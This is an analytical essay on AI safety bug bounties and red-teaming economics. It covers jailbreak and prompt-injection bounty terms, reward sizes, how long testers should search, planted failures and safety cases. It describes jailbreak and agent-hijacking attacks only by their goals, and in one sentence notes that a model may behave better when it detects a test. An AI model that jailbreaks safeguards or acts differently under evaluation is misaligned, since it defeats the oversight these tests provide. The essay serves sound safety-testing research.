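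The UK AI Security Institute offers another comparison because its staff receive steady pay and don't depend on prizes for their living costs. OpenAI says the institute gave it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in its products, enforcement and classifiers. The institute also found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, using manual and automated methods. But OpenAI built special configurations for the staff to test, so their success may owe as much to this access and their skills as to steady pay.

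### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. Applicants had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes and accepted applications for three weeks. It also required that the successful prompt not trigger moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and kept only the $25,000 prize, plus discretionary awards for partial success.

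A prompt doesn't need to be as reliable when there are fewer questions. If it works on each question 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will work on ten questions in a row 35% of the time and on five in a row 59% of the time. The prize may still have been harder to win, because OpenAI had a newer model to protect and may have chosen harder questions.

In July 2026, OpenAI turned the campaign into an ongoing private programme with rolling applications and doubled the prize to $50,000. The tester in an earlier example would search for about 61 hours for $50,000. They would not have started for the old prize, because even at the start the search would have been worth only $50 an hour to them.

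A standing programme lets testers start when they are ready, but the model they are testing can still change. OpenAI accepted jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 only until 27 July, as it had originally announced, and then limited the programme to GPT-5.6. A tester with a promising idea for GPT-5.5 would then have had to check whether it worked on GPT-5.6. Testers will be more willing to take on long searches if OpenAI gives plenty of notice before each change.

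OpenAI does not say in its announcements whether anyone has won one of these prizes. The 2025 and April 2026 terms also put all findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders cannot work out what testers earned per hour or what OpenAI learned.

### Why must a failure happen half the time?

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which began in March 2026, pays up to $7,500, according to Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT. OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time for attacks in which planted text hijacks an agent or makes it leak data. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that all submissions must be consistently reproducible and include clear steps for fixing the problem.

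If a tester sees an agent leak a private file, then repeats the test ten times without another leak, they have good reason to drop the matter, because measuring the failure would take much more work and it would probably not qualify. OpenAI then never hears about a failure that it could measure more easily than the tester can. The rule also encourages testers to look for behaviour that is easy to repeat, which a company's own tests are most likely to have caught already.

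The rule does make reports quick to check. If an attack works half the time, ten runs will almost certainly show it. Ten runs without a failure after a repair are also good evidence that the repair worked, because an attack that still worked half the time would fail ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. For a failure that happens once in 200 runs, OpenAI would need about 1,380 clean runs to be equally confident.

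If a script can repeat the test for 10 cents a run, 1,380 runs cost $138, a small price for confirming a serious data leak. If an employee has to reset accounts and web pages before every run, the test could cost too much to repeat. A fairer rule would accept a low success rate when the tester supplies a script and a full count of successes and failures, and would base the reward on both that rate and the possible damage.

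*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes OpenAI's terms, which allow exceptions for unreliable attacks with a high impact. But testers have to do the measuring before they know whether they will get an exception. If a tester thinks the chance is 25%, even the maximum reward of $7,500 has an expected value of $1,875.

### Larger rewards for software flaws

OpenAI pays much more for ordinary security flaws. It raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026, it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. Pogorelec reports that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000.

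Bonuses can raise these amounts by as much as 72%. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists multipliers of 1.30 for flaws in recent features and 1.15 for a high-quality report, plus a loyalty bonus for established researchers. To reach the advertised maximum of $171,925, the top loyalty multiplier must also be 1.15:

*$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925*

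OpenAI gave that sum as an example and had not paid it to anyone, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In another example from OpenAI, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

Payments under the old terms could be far below the maximum. Three researchers received $6,500 for reporting how they had got into an employee's ChatGPT account and used it to reach some of OpenAI's private code, according to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems*. Another team received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. Punto Informatico cites that payment as evidence that OpenAI paid less than its competitors.

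The table compares the largest rewards from several programmes. The last column shows what chance of winning the reward a tester would need each hour to average $60 an hour.

| Programme | Largest posted reward | Chance needed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | 1 in 125 |
| Google, AI products | $20,000 | 1 in 333 |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | 1 in 583 |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | 1 in 833 |
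| OpenAI, software security, with all bonuses | $171,925 | 1 in 2,865 |

If the aim were to pay for rare failures, safety bounties would need larger prizes than bounties for software flaws, which testers already find fairly often. OpenAI rewarded 409 software flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

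Companies have some reason to pay more for software flaws than for jailbreaks, because they can usually repair software flaws completely and criminals may want to buy them. But a universal jailbreak against a biological safeguard could also be very valuable to someone who wants to cause harm, and it could do much more damage than a software flaw. The difference in prizes probably reflects the longer history of security bounties more than a careful comparison of the damage each could do.

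### Google's rewards and Gray Swan's contests

Google pays $20,000 (the forum essay's figure) for the most serious type of flaw in its most important AI products. Examples include an AI system taking harmful actions on an attacker's behalf or leaking a user's sensitive data. Google pays less for flaws in less important products. Like OpenAI's public programme, Google's excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content.

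Gray Swan's October 2026 contest had $300,000 in prizes for attacks that hijack an agent through text hidden in a web page or other material. At $60 an hour, that would pay for 5,000 hours of search. Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members, according to Kahn. If a tenth of them entered and worked ten hours each, the prizes would average $20 an hour, the same as in Anthropic's first bounty.

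The contest released new scenarios every week until 2 November. This gave testers a reason to return after a week without success, because failing in one scenario was only weak evidence that they would fail in the next. A bounty on a single safeguard lacks this advantage.

### Are the critics right?

**Low payouts.** According to the forum essay, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports when the essay was written, and the recent average was $250, the minimum. The essay suggests this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. It may also be that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI could help outsiders judge between these explanations by publishing how many reports it rejects and why. At $60 an hour, $250 pays for only about four hours of searching and writing the report, so these rewards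 will not support long searches.

OpenAI has kept the scope of its bounties narrow. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that in 2023 the company excluded safety problems because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI still gives a similar reason for excluding most jailbreaks from its public programme. A company that paid for every rude or inaccurate answer would pay for a great many reports and learn little from most of them.

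That argument is weaker for the gravest harms. OpenAI's biology bounty fixes the questions beforehand, which turns a vague problem into a contest with a clear result. The essay recommends paying for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, but broad rules would lead to more disputes over what counts. More contests with fixed questions, covering other serious dangers such as help with cyberattacks, would widen the scope, and testers would still know what they have to do to win.

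OpenAI has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until it has fixed the weakness, and perhaps for longer if the method works on other companies' models. But its agreements with testers also require secrecy about unsuccessful prompts and all communications, so testers cannot use this work to build a reputation and other researchers cannot learn from it.

A developer can publish results while keeping its methods secret. Anthropic also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its current bounty, according to the essay, but the company has published the number of finds in its campaigns, estimates of the time testers spent and, for the first bounty, the amount it paid. OpenAI could publish the same figures for its biology programme without revealing how any attack worked.

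**Barriers to entry.** Both companies choose who may test their biological safeguards. This limits how many strangers practise extracting dangerous information, and saves staff from reading thousands of poor reports. Fewer than 3% of users passed even one level of Anthropic's public demonstration, which suggests that open entry would bring in many poor reports.

Selection can also exclude good testers who have no obvious qualifications. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The essay proposes a test environment without sensitive information, where newcomers could show their skill before applying to a private programme. Gray Swan already offers something similar, with year-round beginners' challenges, training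 certificates, and invitations for the best performers to do paid testing.

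## How much search is enough, and what does an unclaimed bounty show?

An AI developer whose testers keep reporting no failures has to decide when to stop paying them. Programmers who run automated tests have the same problem, and Böhme (2018) proposed in *Assurance in Software Testing* that they weigh the cost of more testing against the remaining risk. On that view, a developer has searched enough when another hour of testing would cost more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

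Suppose that releasing the safeguard in the running example would cost the developer $5 million on average if it still had a universal jailbreak, and nothing if testers had found the jailbreak first. Under the stopping rule from Halac and colleagues, the developer should then keep searching until its belief that a jailbreak exists falls to 1.2%, when an hour of search prevents an expected loss of $60. Starting from 20%, that takes about 3,000 hours without a find. By then the break-even prize has risen to $5 million, the same as the loss. A developer that pays only for finds should stop there too, because any larger prize would exceed the average loss from the jailbreak.

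Using the earlier symbols, with *L* for the loss, the general rule is:

*fruitless hours before stopping = (1 ÷ f) × ln[(b ÷ (1 − b)) × (fL ÷ c − 1)]*

| Loss if the jailbreak stays hidden | Belief at which to stop | Fruitless hours |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 12% | 606 |
| $5 million | 1.2% | 3,024 |
| $50 million | 0.12% | 5,338 |
| $500 million | 0.012% | 7,642 |

Each tenfold increase in the loss adds roughly 2,300 to 2,400 hours. In every row, the developer stops when the remaining expected loss falls to $60,000, the average cost of finding a jailbreak if one exists.

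The amount of search needed also depends on how likely the developer thinks it is, before searching, that a failure exists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Given this record, a developer might start at 90% instead of 20%, and should then search for about 6,600 hours to guard against a $5 million loss.

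A developer will stop searching too early if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a jailbreak would cost society $500 million, of which the developer would pay $5 million. If the developer stops after about 3,000 hours of search, society faces an expected loss of $6 million. Another 4,600 hours would cost at most $277,000 and remove about 99% of that loss, but the developer has no financial reason to pay for them. A government could make the developer liable for more of the harm, or pay for the extra hours.

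### Stopping the search and releasing the model

More searching can cost more than it saves even when the risk is still high. If the find rate were 0.00001, the first hour of search would reduce the expected loss by only $10, so the developer shouldn't pay $60 for it. But the chance of a jailbreak would still be 20%, and the expected loss $1 million. The developer would need better testers, a stronger safeguard or a more limited release.

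Kaur gives a separate rule for releasing a model. The odds that it is unsafe should be no higher than the loss from an unnecessary delay divided by the loss from an unsafe release. If an unsafe release would cause 100 times the loss, the odds must fall to 1 to 100. The running example starts at odds of 1 to 4, so reaching that level would take about 3,200 hours of searching without finding a failure.

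Fixed lists of test prompts can require far more work. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%. By Kaur's calculation, the developer needs 915 harmless answers in a row to shift the odds by a factor of 100 toward the lower rate. If both rates are 100 times lower, the developer needs about 92,000.

Those figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial. Kaur counts a skilled tester's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 queries, because the tester chooses each query based on the last. The hours in the running example need similar care, because 1,000 hours spent by one tester on a mistaken idea provide much less evidence than the same total spent by several testers exploring different ideas.

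### Can a prize measure the cost of breaking a system?

A developer that can't count hours reliably might look at the size of its unclaimed prize instead. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed rating software by its "cost to break", the lowest cost at which anyone could expect to find and exploit a flaw. A company would offer a reward for every new flaw and repair each one until the reports stopped. It could then claim that breaking its product costs at least as much as the reward, since anyone who could find a flaw for less would have collected the money. The price paid for a flaw in a competitor's product would set an upper limit on that product's cost to break.

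Schechter suggested starting with a small reward and raising it gradually, so that the company doesn't overpay for easy flaws. A tester who finds one easily may want to wait for a larger reward, but risks someone else reporting it first.

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) recognised this as a reverse Dutch auction, in which the buyer raises the price until a seller accepts. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour. After two weeks without a report, it reaches $436. The company then releases the product and restarts the reward at $250, which it advertises as a security assurance. Each valid report resets the reward to its starting level.

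In Schechter's design, a trusted third party judges the reports, so that a company can't avoid paying by claiming that it already knew about a flaw. Ozment added further rules to attract testers and discourage cheating:

- The third party also holds the prize money that the company has promised.
- The company commits to running the auction for a minimum time or until it has paid out a minimum sum.
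- The first rewards are high, because testers must learn the product before they can find anything.
- The company withholds part of a reward if criminals exploit the flaw before it can release a repair.

Schechter's inference needs adjusting when the failure may not exist. Suppose a $290,000 prize goes unclaimed in the running example. Testers who think there is a 20% chance that a jailbreak exists need a prize of $300,000 to start, so none of them has looked. If the jailbreak exists, finding it would take 1,000 hours on average and cost $60,000, but Schechter's reasoning would put the cost to break at $290,000 or more.

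A criminal motivated by money may have the same doubts as the testers and stay away too. But the unclaimed prize is no reassurance about someone who already has a clue to the failure, or who wants to cause harm regardless of the expected profit.

Testers start to search when the prize exceeds $300,000, and their failed searches are then evidence about the safeguard. A larger prize provides no such evidence if nobody searches because of it.

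A more direct way to measure the cost to break a model is to pay experts to search, and to record how long they take to succeed. AISI did this for two models released six months apart, and its experts took 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the better-protected model. Models can be compared this way only when the experts succeed.

### Why a prize may go unclaimed

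*The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) compares these contests to a homeowner offering $10,000 to anyone who can break in and steal a book. If nobody claims the money, the house may still be insecure. Perhaps no skilled burglar heard about the offer, or one got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal.

People who know about a prize may decide it isn't worth their time. Schneier assumed a rate of $125 an hour for a competent codebreaker, so a $10,000 prize would cover only two weeks of work. The codebreaker might also doubt that an unfamiliar company would judge the contest fairly. Schneier thought people with the necessary skill would do better to take paid work or analyse a system whose flaws they could publish.

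A prize can also go unclaimed because its rules make winning harder than breaking the system. In the 1980s, the designers of an encryption method called FEAL published a coded message and offered a prize for reading it. Nobody won, but cryptographers repeatedly broke the method in other ways. Similarly, if an AI developer requires a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question on a list, the prize could go unclaimed even though testers know how to get several dangerous answers.

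An unclaimed bounty is also weaker evidence if another buyer pays more for the flaw. Schechter argued that a tester would make more by reporting a flaw than by selling it to a criminal who offered less than the bounty. Ozment pointed out that this argument doesn't cover flaws that are worth more than the bounty on the black market, or flaws that the finder would rather exploit. A tester could also collect the bounty and then sell the flaw before the company repairs it. So an unclaimed bounty is good evidence only if skilled people know about it, trust it and have no better offer.

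A bounty's age can be misleading too. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates the chance that a flaw survives repeated rounds of testing by multiplying its chances of surviving each round. The result depends on how much opportunity testers have had to find the flaw, and they may search less over time. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding it in the first month, and that chance halves every month after that. The flaw then has an 81% chance of never being found, so a bounty unclaimed for ten years is hardly better evidence that there is no flaw than a bounty unclaimed for one year.

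### What if testers worked only half the hours?

Hourly contracts seem to solve this problem because the developer has a bill for the search. But testers may have idled for some of the hours they billed. In the running example, the developer's belief after 1,000 claimed hours should depend on how many of them were real:

| Real search in 1,000 claimed hours | Chance that a jailbreak exists |
|---|---|
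| All of it | 8.4% |
| Half of it | 13.2% |
| Either all or none, equally likely | 14.6% |
| None | 20% |

The third row is worse than the second, even though the average search is the same. It also limits what the developer can learn from more hours. If there is a 50% chance that the whole team idles throughout the contract, no number of claimed hours can bring the developer's belief below 11%.

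Idle hours can also lead the developer to stop too soon. After 3,000 claimed hours, it would estimate a 1.2% chance of a jailbreak and end the search. If testers had worked only half of those hours, the chance would be 5.3%, and the expected loss would be about $264,000 instead of $60,000.

Honest uncertainty about hours has a similar effect. Estimates for Anthropic's first bounty ranged from 3,241 to 7,417 hours. With that range, the chance of a jailbreak in the running example could be anywhere from 1% to 0.015%.

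Automated testing is easier to measure because a computer records every input. *STADS* (2018) compares it to a biologist's search for new species, with each path through a program counting as a species. The chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability. The chance of a new path can be roughly estimated as one divided by the number of inputs since the last new path. After 100 hours of one campaign, this estimate was about one in 50 million.

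An AI developer could keep a similar record of new kinds of partial failure. If testers are still finding a new kind every 20 hours, they have not exhausted the ways to attack the system. A long period without a new kind is harder to interpret, because the testers may have run out of ideas or stopped working.

### Estimating the search from recovered plants

Planted failures let a developer measure what testers find without knowing how long they worked. Suppose the developer plants 40 failures, each as hard to find as the jailbreak. Testers who search for all 1,000 hours should find about 25, while those who work only half the time should find about 16. The developer can put the share they missed straight into Bayes' rule:

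*belief = (b × share missed) ÷ (b × share missed + 1 − b)*

If testers find 16 of the 40, they have missed 60%, and the chance that an undiscovered jailbreak exists is 13%. Unlike a count of hours, this estimate accounts for testers who lack skill or repeat one another's work.

The estimate is still imprecise. With 16 finds out of 40, the testers' true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 57%, which puts the chance of a jailbreak between about 10% and 16%. Even if they found all 40 plants, they might miss up to 7% of similar failures, at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance of a jailbreak could then be as high as 1.8%, above the 1.2% at which the developer should stop. To rule out a chance above 1.2%, the testers would need to find every one of about 60 plants.

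The plants must also be as hard to find as the real failure. If each had a find rate of 0.02 per hour, testers who worked half the hours would almost certainly find all 40. The formula would then give a chance close to zero, when the correct figure is 13%. Easy plants can still help the developer estimate hours if it replaces each one after a find. Ten finds at a rate of 0.02 per hour suggest about 500 hours of real search.

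*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) showed that the share of planted bugs a search finds can greatly overstate the share of real bugs it finds. The study tested eight fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs into software to make it crash, and used more than 80 years of processor time. In 16 test programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs, or 85%. They found none of the 50 known real bugs that some of these programs also contained, though at the same rate they would have found about 42.

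Bundt and colleagues think the locations of the bugs may explain the difference. Tools that plant bugs usually put them along the path a working input takes through a program, so that some input can trigger each one. The planted bugs therefore end up in the code that fuzzers reach most easily. Newer tools plant harder bugs, but these are still easier to find than real ones.

AI developers will probably have a similar problem, since the easiest failures for them to plant are those they already understand. A high recovery rate then shows that testers did search and can find familiar failures, but it may reveal little about their ability to find unfamiliar ones. A low rate is more informative, because testers who miss easy planted failures will probably miss harder failures too.

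As a related check, Kaur recommends running the same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much to trust a clean result. The check can also overstate how well testers would find failures in the real model if that model behaves better when it detects a test.

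### What a safety case requires of its testers

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is acceptably low. According to the textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, assurance ultimately depends on whether capable, motivated people have attacked the system. In their 2025 example of a safety case, Clymer and colleagues explicitly claim that capable, motivated testers have done so, and the argument for release depends on that claim.

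The hypothetical developer wants to stop novices from using an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. It assumes a novice has less than $30,000 to spend. Contractors and bounty hunters try to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how many answers each person gets in a given time. It then estimates how much the safeguards would slow a novice down, how many novices would give up, and how much harm the rest might do.

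The developer can therefore release a system that has a jailbreak, provided that almost all novices would give up before finding it. But idle testers inflate the estimate of how long finding it takes. If a contractor bills 200 hours and works 100, every answer appears to take twice as long to obtain, and the safeguards look stronger than they are.

Clymer and colleagues list what the developer must show about its testers:

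- The contractors have a record of evading safeguards, and on average the testers are more competent than a novice.
- They have at least the same information and resources as a novice, including a cash budget and access to jailbreaks that other people have published or put up for sale.
- They can earn large sums by succeeding, and their pay rewards the same behaviour that a real attacker would need, such as avoiding a ban.
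- They have no competing interest, such as shares in the developer.

Contractors who would receive the flat wage even without searching still need a bonus as large as the break-even prize. A developer that offers less needs other evidence of effort, such as logs, interviews or planted failures that the contractors found, to describe them as well motivated.

Clymer and colleagues also have testers continue after release, for months at a time if necessary, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share what they find. Ozment noted that customers of ordinary software similarly use a new product in ways its testers did not anticipate, and often report a flurry of bugs. A developer that stopped at 3,000 hours may therefore have good reason to resume testing after release.

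If testing shows that the risk will soon exceed the agreed limit, the hypothetical developer has a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to reach the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was short enough. A month would be too long if someone could use the jailbreak to do serious harm within days.

The developer in the example also watches the black market and buys jailbreaks if their price falls below what a novice might pay. This applies Schechter's upper limit. If a working jailbreak is on sale for $5,000, a novice can break the safeguard for that price, even if the developer's $50,000 bounty is still unclaimed.

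## Do laboratory results on contracts hold in real bounty markets?

Much of the evidence on how people respond to wages and prizes comes from students adding numbers and online workers pressing keys. Relying on the size of these results is much riskier for a developer than relying on their direction. For example, people on Mechanical Turk worked about 6.6% less for a 1% chance of $1 than for a certain cent. Assuming that testers will also work less is safer than assuming that the shortfall will again be about 6.6%.

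Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, explain why the direction of an effect carries over to a new setting more easily than its size. The direction carries over if the same change always pushes behaviour the same way and nothing in the new setting reverses it. The size carries over only if each extra dollar has the same effect whatever the starting amount, and that effect does not depend on anything else that differs between the settings.

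Bounties violate these conditions even when the setting stays the same. In the running example, the tester won't start searching for less than $300,000, so raising the prize from $100,000 to $200,000 has no effect, while raising it from $250,000 to $350,000 starts the search. An elasticity measured in one range of prizes can therefore be badly wrong in another.

### The dispute over laboratory evidence

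In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007), Levitt and List argue that laboratory behaviour depends on moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes, as well as money. They focus mainly on experiments about fairness and generosity. Participants know a researcher is recording what they do, so they may behave better than they would at work.

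According to Kessler and Vesterlund, the economist Colin Camerer replied in 2010 that these influences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can redesign an experiment to resemble a particular market. He saw no evidence that experiments designed this way fail to predict behaviour in that market. He also argued that an experiment has to predict behaviour in a particular market if it is meant to guide policy, but not if it tests general principles. A developer setting a bounty needs an experiment that predicts how testers in the bounty market will behave.

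Kessler and Vesterlund object that a general principle should at least predict the direction of an effect outside the laboratory. They think both sides largely agree that directions carry over, and they know of no case where the differences under dispute reversed one. But their own example of charity auctions comes close. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid, including the losers. This format raised more money than others in laboratory experiments, which assumed that everyone would take part, but it raised less in field studies because many potential donors stayed away. A bounty has the same structure, since every hunter pays for their own search and most get nothing back, and hunters can also stay away.

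There is less disagreement about whether the size of an effect carries over. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, cites a 2023 project that studied whether competition affects moral behaviour by assigning thousands of people to many experimental designs. The results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. If the size of an effect changes that much between experiments, a developer can't expect it to stay the same in a bounty market.

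*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) compared laboratory and field results more broadly, using 1,568 estimates from 44 published studies. After correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, they found that financial incentives had a weak effect in the laboratory and almost none in the field. The laboratory effect was a partial correlation of 0.07, so incentives explained about half a percent of the variation in performance that other variables left unexplained.

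This is a reason not to expect too much from a bonus, but the studies covered things as different as school grades, blood donations, games and paid work. A bounty also has to persuade skilled people to start searching, which is different from making people work harder at a task they are already doing.

List co-wrote the 2007 critique but now defends laboratory experiments. He argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, so economists need both. The distinction is useful to developers because a contractor usually takes the contract on offer, much as a laboratory participant does, while a bounty hunter chooses among programmes. A developer therefore needs market evidence to predict what a larger bounty will do.

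### What happens to a generous wage outside the laboratory?

Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, tested generous wages on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They hired 19 students for six hours to enter a library's books into a database. The advertisement offered $12 an hour, but nine students learned on arrival that they would get $20. In the first 90 minutes, the better-paid students entered an average of 51.7 books and the others 40.7. After that, the groups' output did not differ significantly.

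In a second experiment, 23 students went door to door raising money for a research centre. Ten earned the advertised $10 an hour, and 13 got a surprise raise to $20. Before lunch, the better-paid students collected $11.00 an hour and the others $6.40. After lunch, the better-paid students collected $7.03 an hour and the others $6.63.

Both samples were tiny, so Gneezy and List could have missed a small lasting effect. They also used one-sided tests, and the early difference in the library would not have reached the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. But the raise was not worth its cost to the employer even before the extra effort faded. In the first 90 minutes, each book cost 44 cents in wages at $12 an hour and 58 cents at $20. In the fundraising job, an extra $10 an hour brought in only $4.60 more during the best hours.

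Later studies found different effects of generous wages on effort. *Gift Exchange in the Workplace* lists eight possible reasons, including small samples, raises that were too small, tired workers and workers who hoped to be hired again. Its own experiment used data-entry workers under conditions meant to rule out all eight, and the workers behaved as if they cared only about their own pay and effort.

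DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) found in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* that the answer depends on what counts as effort. In their first experiment, 446 people stuffed envelopes for charities and a grocery store. Unexpectedly doubling their pay had no significant effect on how fast they worked. A piece rate of 20 cents an envelope raised output by only 12% compared with no piece rate.

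The second experiment measured how long people were willing to stay. DellaVigna and colleagues paid 300 people $60 for two hours of data entry, then asked them to help for up to another hour.

| Offer | Average extra work |
|---|---|
| No pay for the extra time | 2.5 minutes |
| An unexpected $15 gift, but no pay for the extra time | 8.1 minutes |
| 25 cents a minute | 15.6 minutes |
| 50 cents a minute | 29.9 minutes |

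The gift produced extra work, but much less than the same money paid by the minute. When the researchers paid 50 cents a minute, they spent about $15 per person and got 27 more minutes than from people who were offered nothing. The same amount given as a gift brought fewer than six extra minutes. In another group, people who received a $15 thermos before the first two hours also stayed longer, so the goodwill did not fade as quickly as it seemed to in the library.

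Most laboratory experiments fix the session length, so they can measure only how hard people work during it, but bounty hunters also decide how many hours to work. DellaVigna and colleagues found that working time responded much more to pay than speed did, so the reward for a bounty should matter more than laboratory results suggest. An hourly contract with fixed hours is closer to the envelope job, where extra pay had little effect.

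Laboratory experiments may also differ from real jobs in the details of the work. Kessler and Vesterlund describe laboratory work by Kessler in which the response to a generous wage depended on how rich the employer was relative to the worker, how much the employer gained from extra effort, and what choices the worker had. But when DellaVigna and colleagues told workers that a donor would match the money their envelopes raised, output rose by only 1.6%, which could easily be chance. People worked 10% faster when a charity would use the envelopes than when they were only practising. Testers may likewise care whether the developer uses their results, but telling them exactly how valuable a find would be may make little difference.

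### Which way should each difference push?

Laboratory researchers usually assign contracts, but bounty hunters choose theirs. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills*, studied this choice in a field experiment on an algorithm design contest. Cash prizes doubled problem-solving performance, and so did a preference for working under competition. Sorting people by skill improved performance by only 5%, and worked best with a cash prize. People who choose bounties will therefore tend to do better under them than contractors whom a developer moves onto bounties. A larger prize should also be more effective in a bounty market than in a laboratory, because it can draw hunters away from other companies.

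Differences in skill make the result harder to predict. Almost anyone can press two keys, so the average response in that experiment describes many of the participants fairly well. In a bounty market, the outcome may depend on whether the prize exceeds the break-even point of five or six experts, as it may have for Google's top-tier bugs, and researchers can't find that point from a laboratory average.

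Long searches should make both generous wages and unlikely prizes less effective. Gratitude for a generous wage may fade within a day, and a tester who wins nothing after six months loses far more income than a lab subject who wins nothing after ten minutes of key-pressing. Time can even reverse a result. Kessler and Vesterlund give the example of Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone buys. In early laboratory experiments, where the price fell every second, these auctions raised less than sealed bids. A field study in which the price fell once a day found the opposite. Researchers later reproduced both results in a laboratory by changing how quickly the price fell.

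In laboratory experiments, researchers usually tell participants the odds of success, but testers in bounty markets have to guess them. Testers may search more at first as a result, because bounties tend to attract optimists, but they should search less as weeks pass without a find. A larger prize also has less effect on testers who think a safeguard is sound, because they don't believe that more effort will help. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment on Mechanical Turk which found that higher bonuses work when people believe that effort improves their results.

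In most experiments, a computer applies the payment rule and everyone trusts it. In bounty markets, the payer judges the reports, so bounty hunters value a posted prize at less than its stated amount. Bounties should therefore be less effective than experiments suggest. A larger prize can also attract worthless reports, a problem that laboratories avoid by scoring automatically.

Reputation should make fixed pay work better in real markets than in experiments between strangers. Gneezy and List reminded the library workers that the job was a one-off so that nobody would work harder in the hope of another. Testers often hope for another contract, but this helps only if the developer can tell a careful search from an idle one. Public credit for a find can also make a bounty more attractive, unless the rules require secrecy. Other buyers make a bounty less attractive, and laboratory experiments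 leave them out because nobody else would buy the answers to the arithmetic problems used as tasks.

The last difference is scrutiny. When a researcher is watching, people have a reason to look diligent even on a fixed wage. A contractor working alone at home may feel less of this pressure, though query logs restore some of it.

### What do software contests show about prizes and rivals?

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, examined 2,775 people in 755 programming contests that assigned entrants at random. They found that most people did worse when they faced more rivals. The weakest entrants barely reacted, and the decline grew with ability until close to the top, where the most skilled did better.

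*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers an explanation for the experts' response. As more people enter, the best score among an expert's rivals is likely to rise, so the expert has to work harder to beat it. This applies to contests that reward the best entry, but in a bounty for a universal jailbreak, any valid jailbreak wins, regardless of its elegance. An expert may still hurry to be first, but has less reason to put in more work overall. The improvement among top programmers is therefore weak evidence that a crowded bounty would motivate the best testers.

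A sponsor also cares whether anyone succeeds. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests and found that extra rivals reduced each person's incentive to work but raised the chance that somebody would find an exceptional solution. When the problem was highly uncertain, the second effect was larger and rivals discouraged each other less.

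Searching for a rare failure is highly uncertain, so this result supports inviting more testers. It also matches the prediction by Gersbach and colleagues that extra invitations help when each searcher has a low chance of success. But the contest data can't show how people react when there may be no solution.

The table compares five predictions from theory or the laboratory with evidence from outside it. The verdicts concern only direction.

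| Subject | Prediction | Evidence outside the laboratory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair wages | A generous fixed wage produces lasting extra effort | Gneezy and List saw it fade within hours | Contradicted in short jobs |
| Small-chance prizes | People work less for a 1% chance than for a certain payment of equal average value | Bounty programmes have apparently never compared the two | Untested |
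| Prize size | A larger prize brings more finds | Google received many more top-tier bugs, but the evidence on total bugs is weak | Supported for valuable bugs |
| Number of rivals | Each person works less as rivals join | Most programmers did worse, but the most skilled did better | Supported for most people |
| Planted targets | Planting failures leads testers to find more real ones | Airports plant fake threats, but bounty programmes have apparently not tested the idea | Untested |

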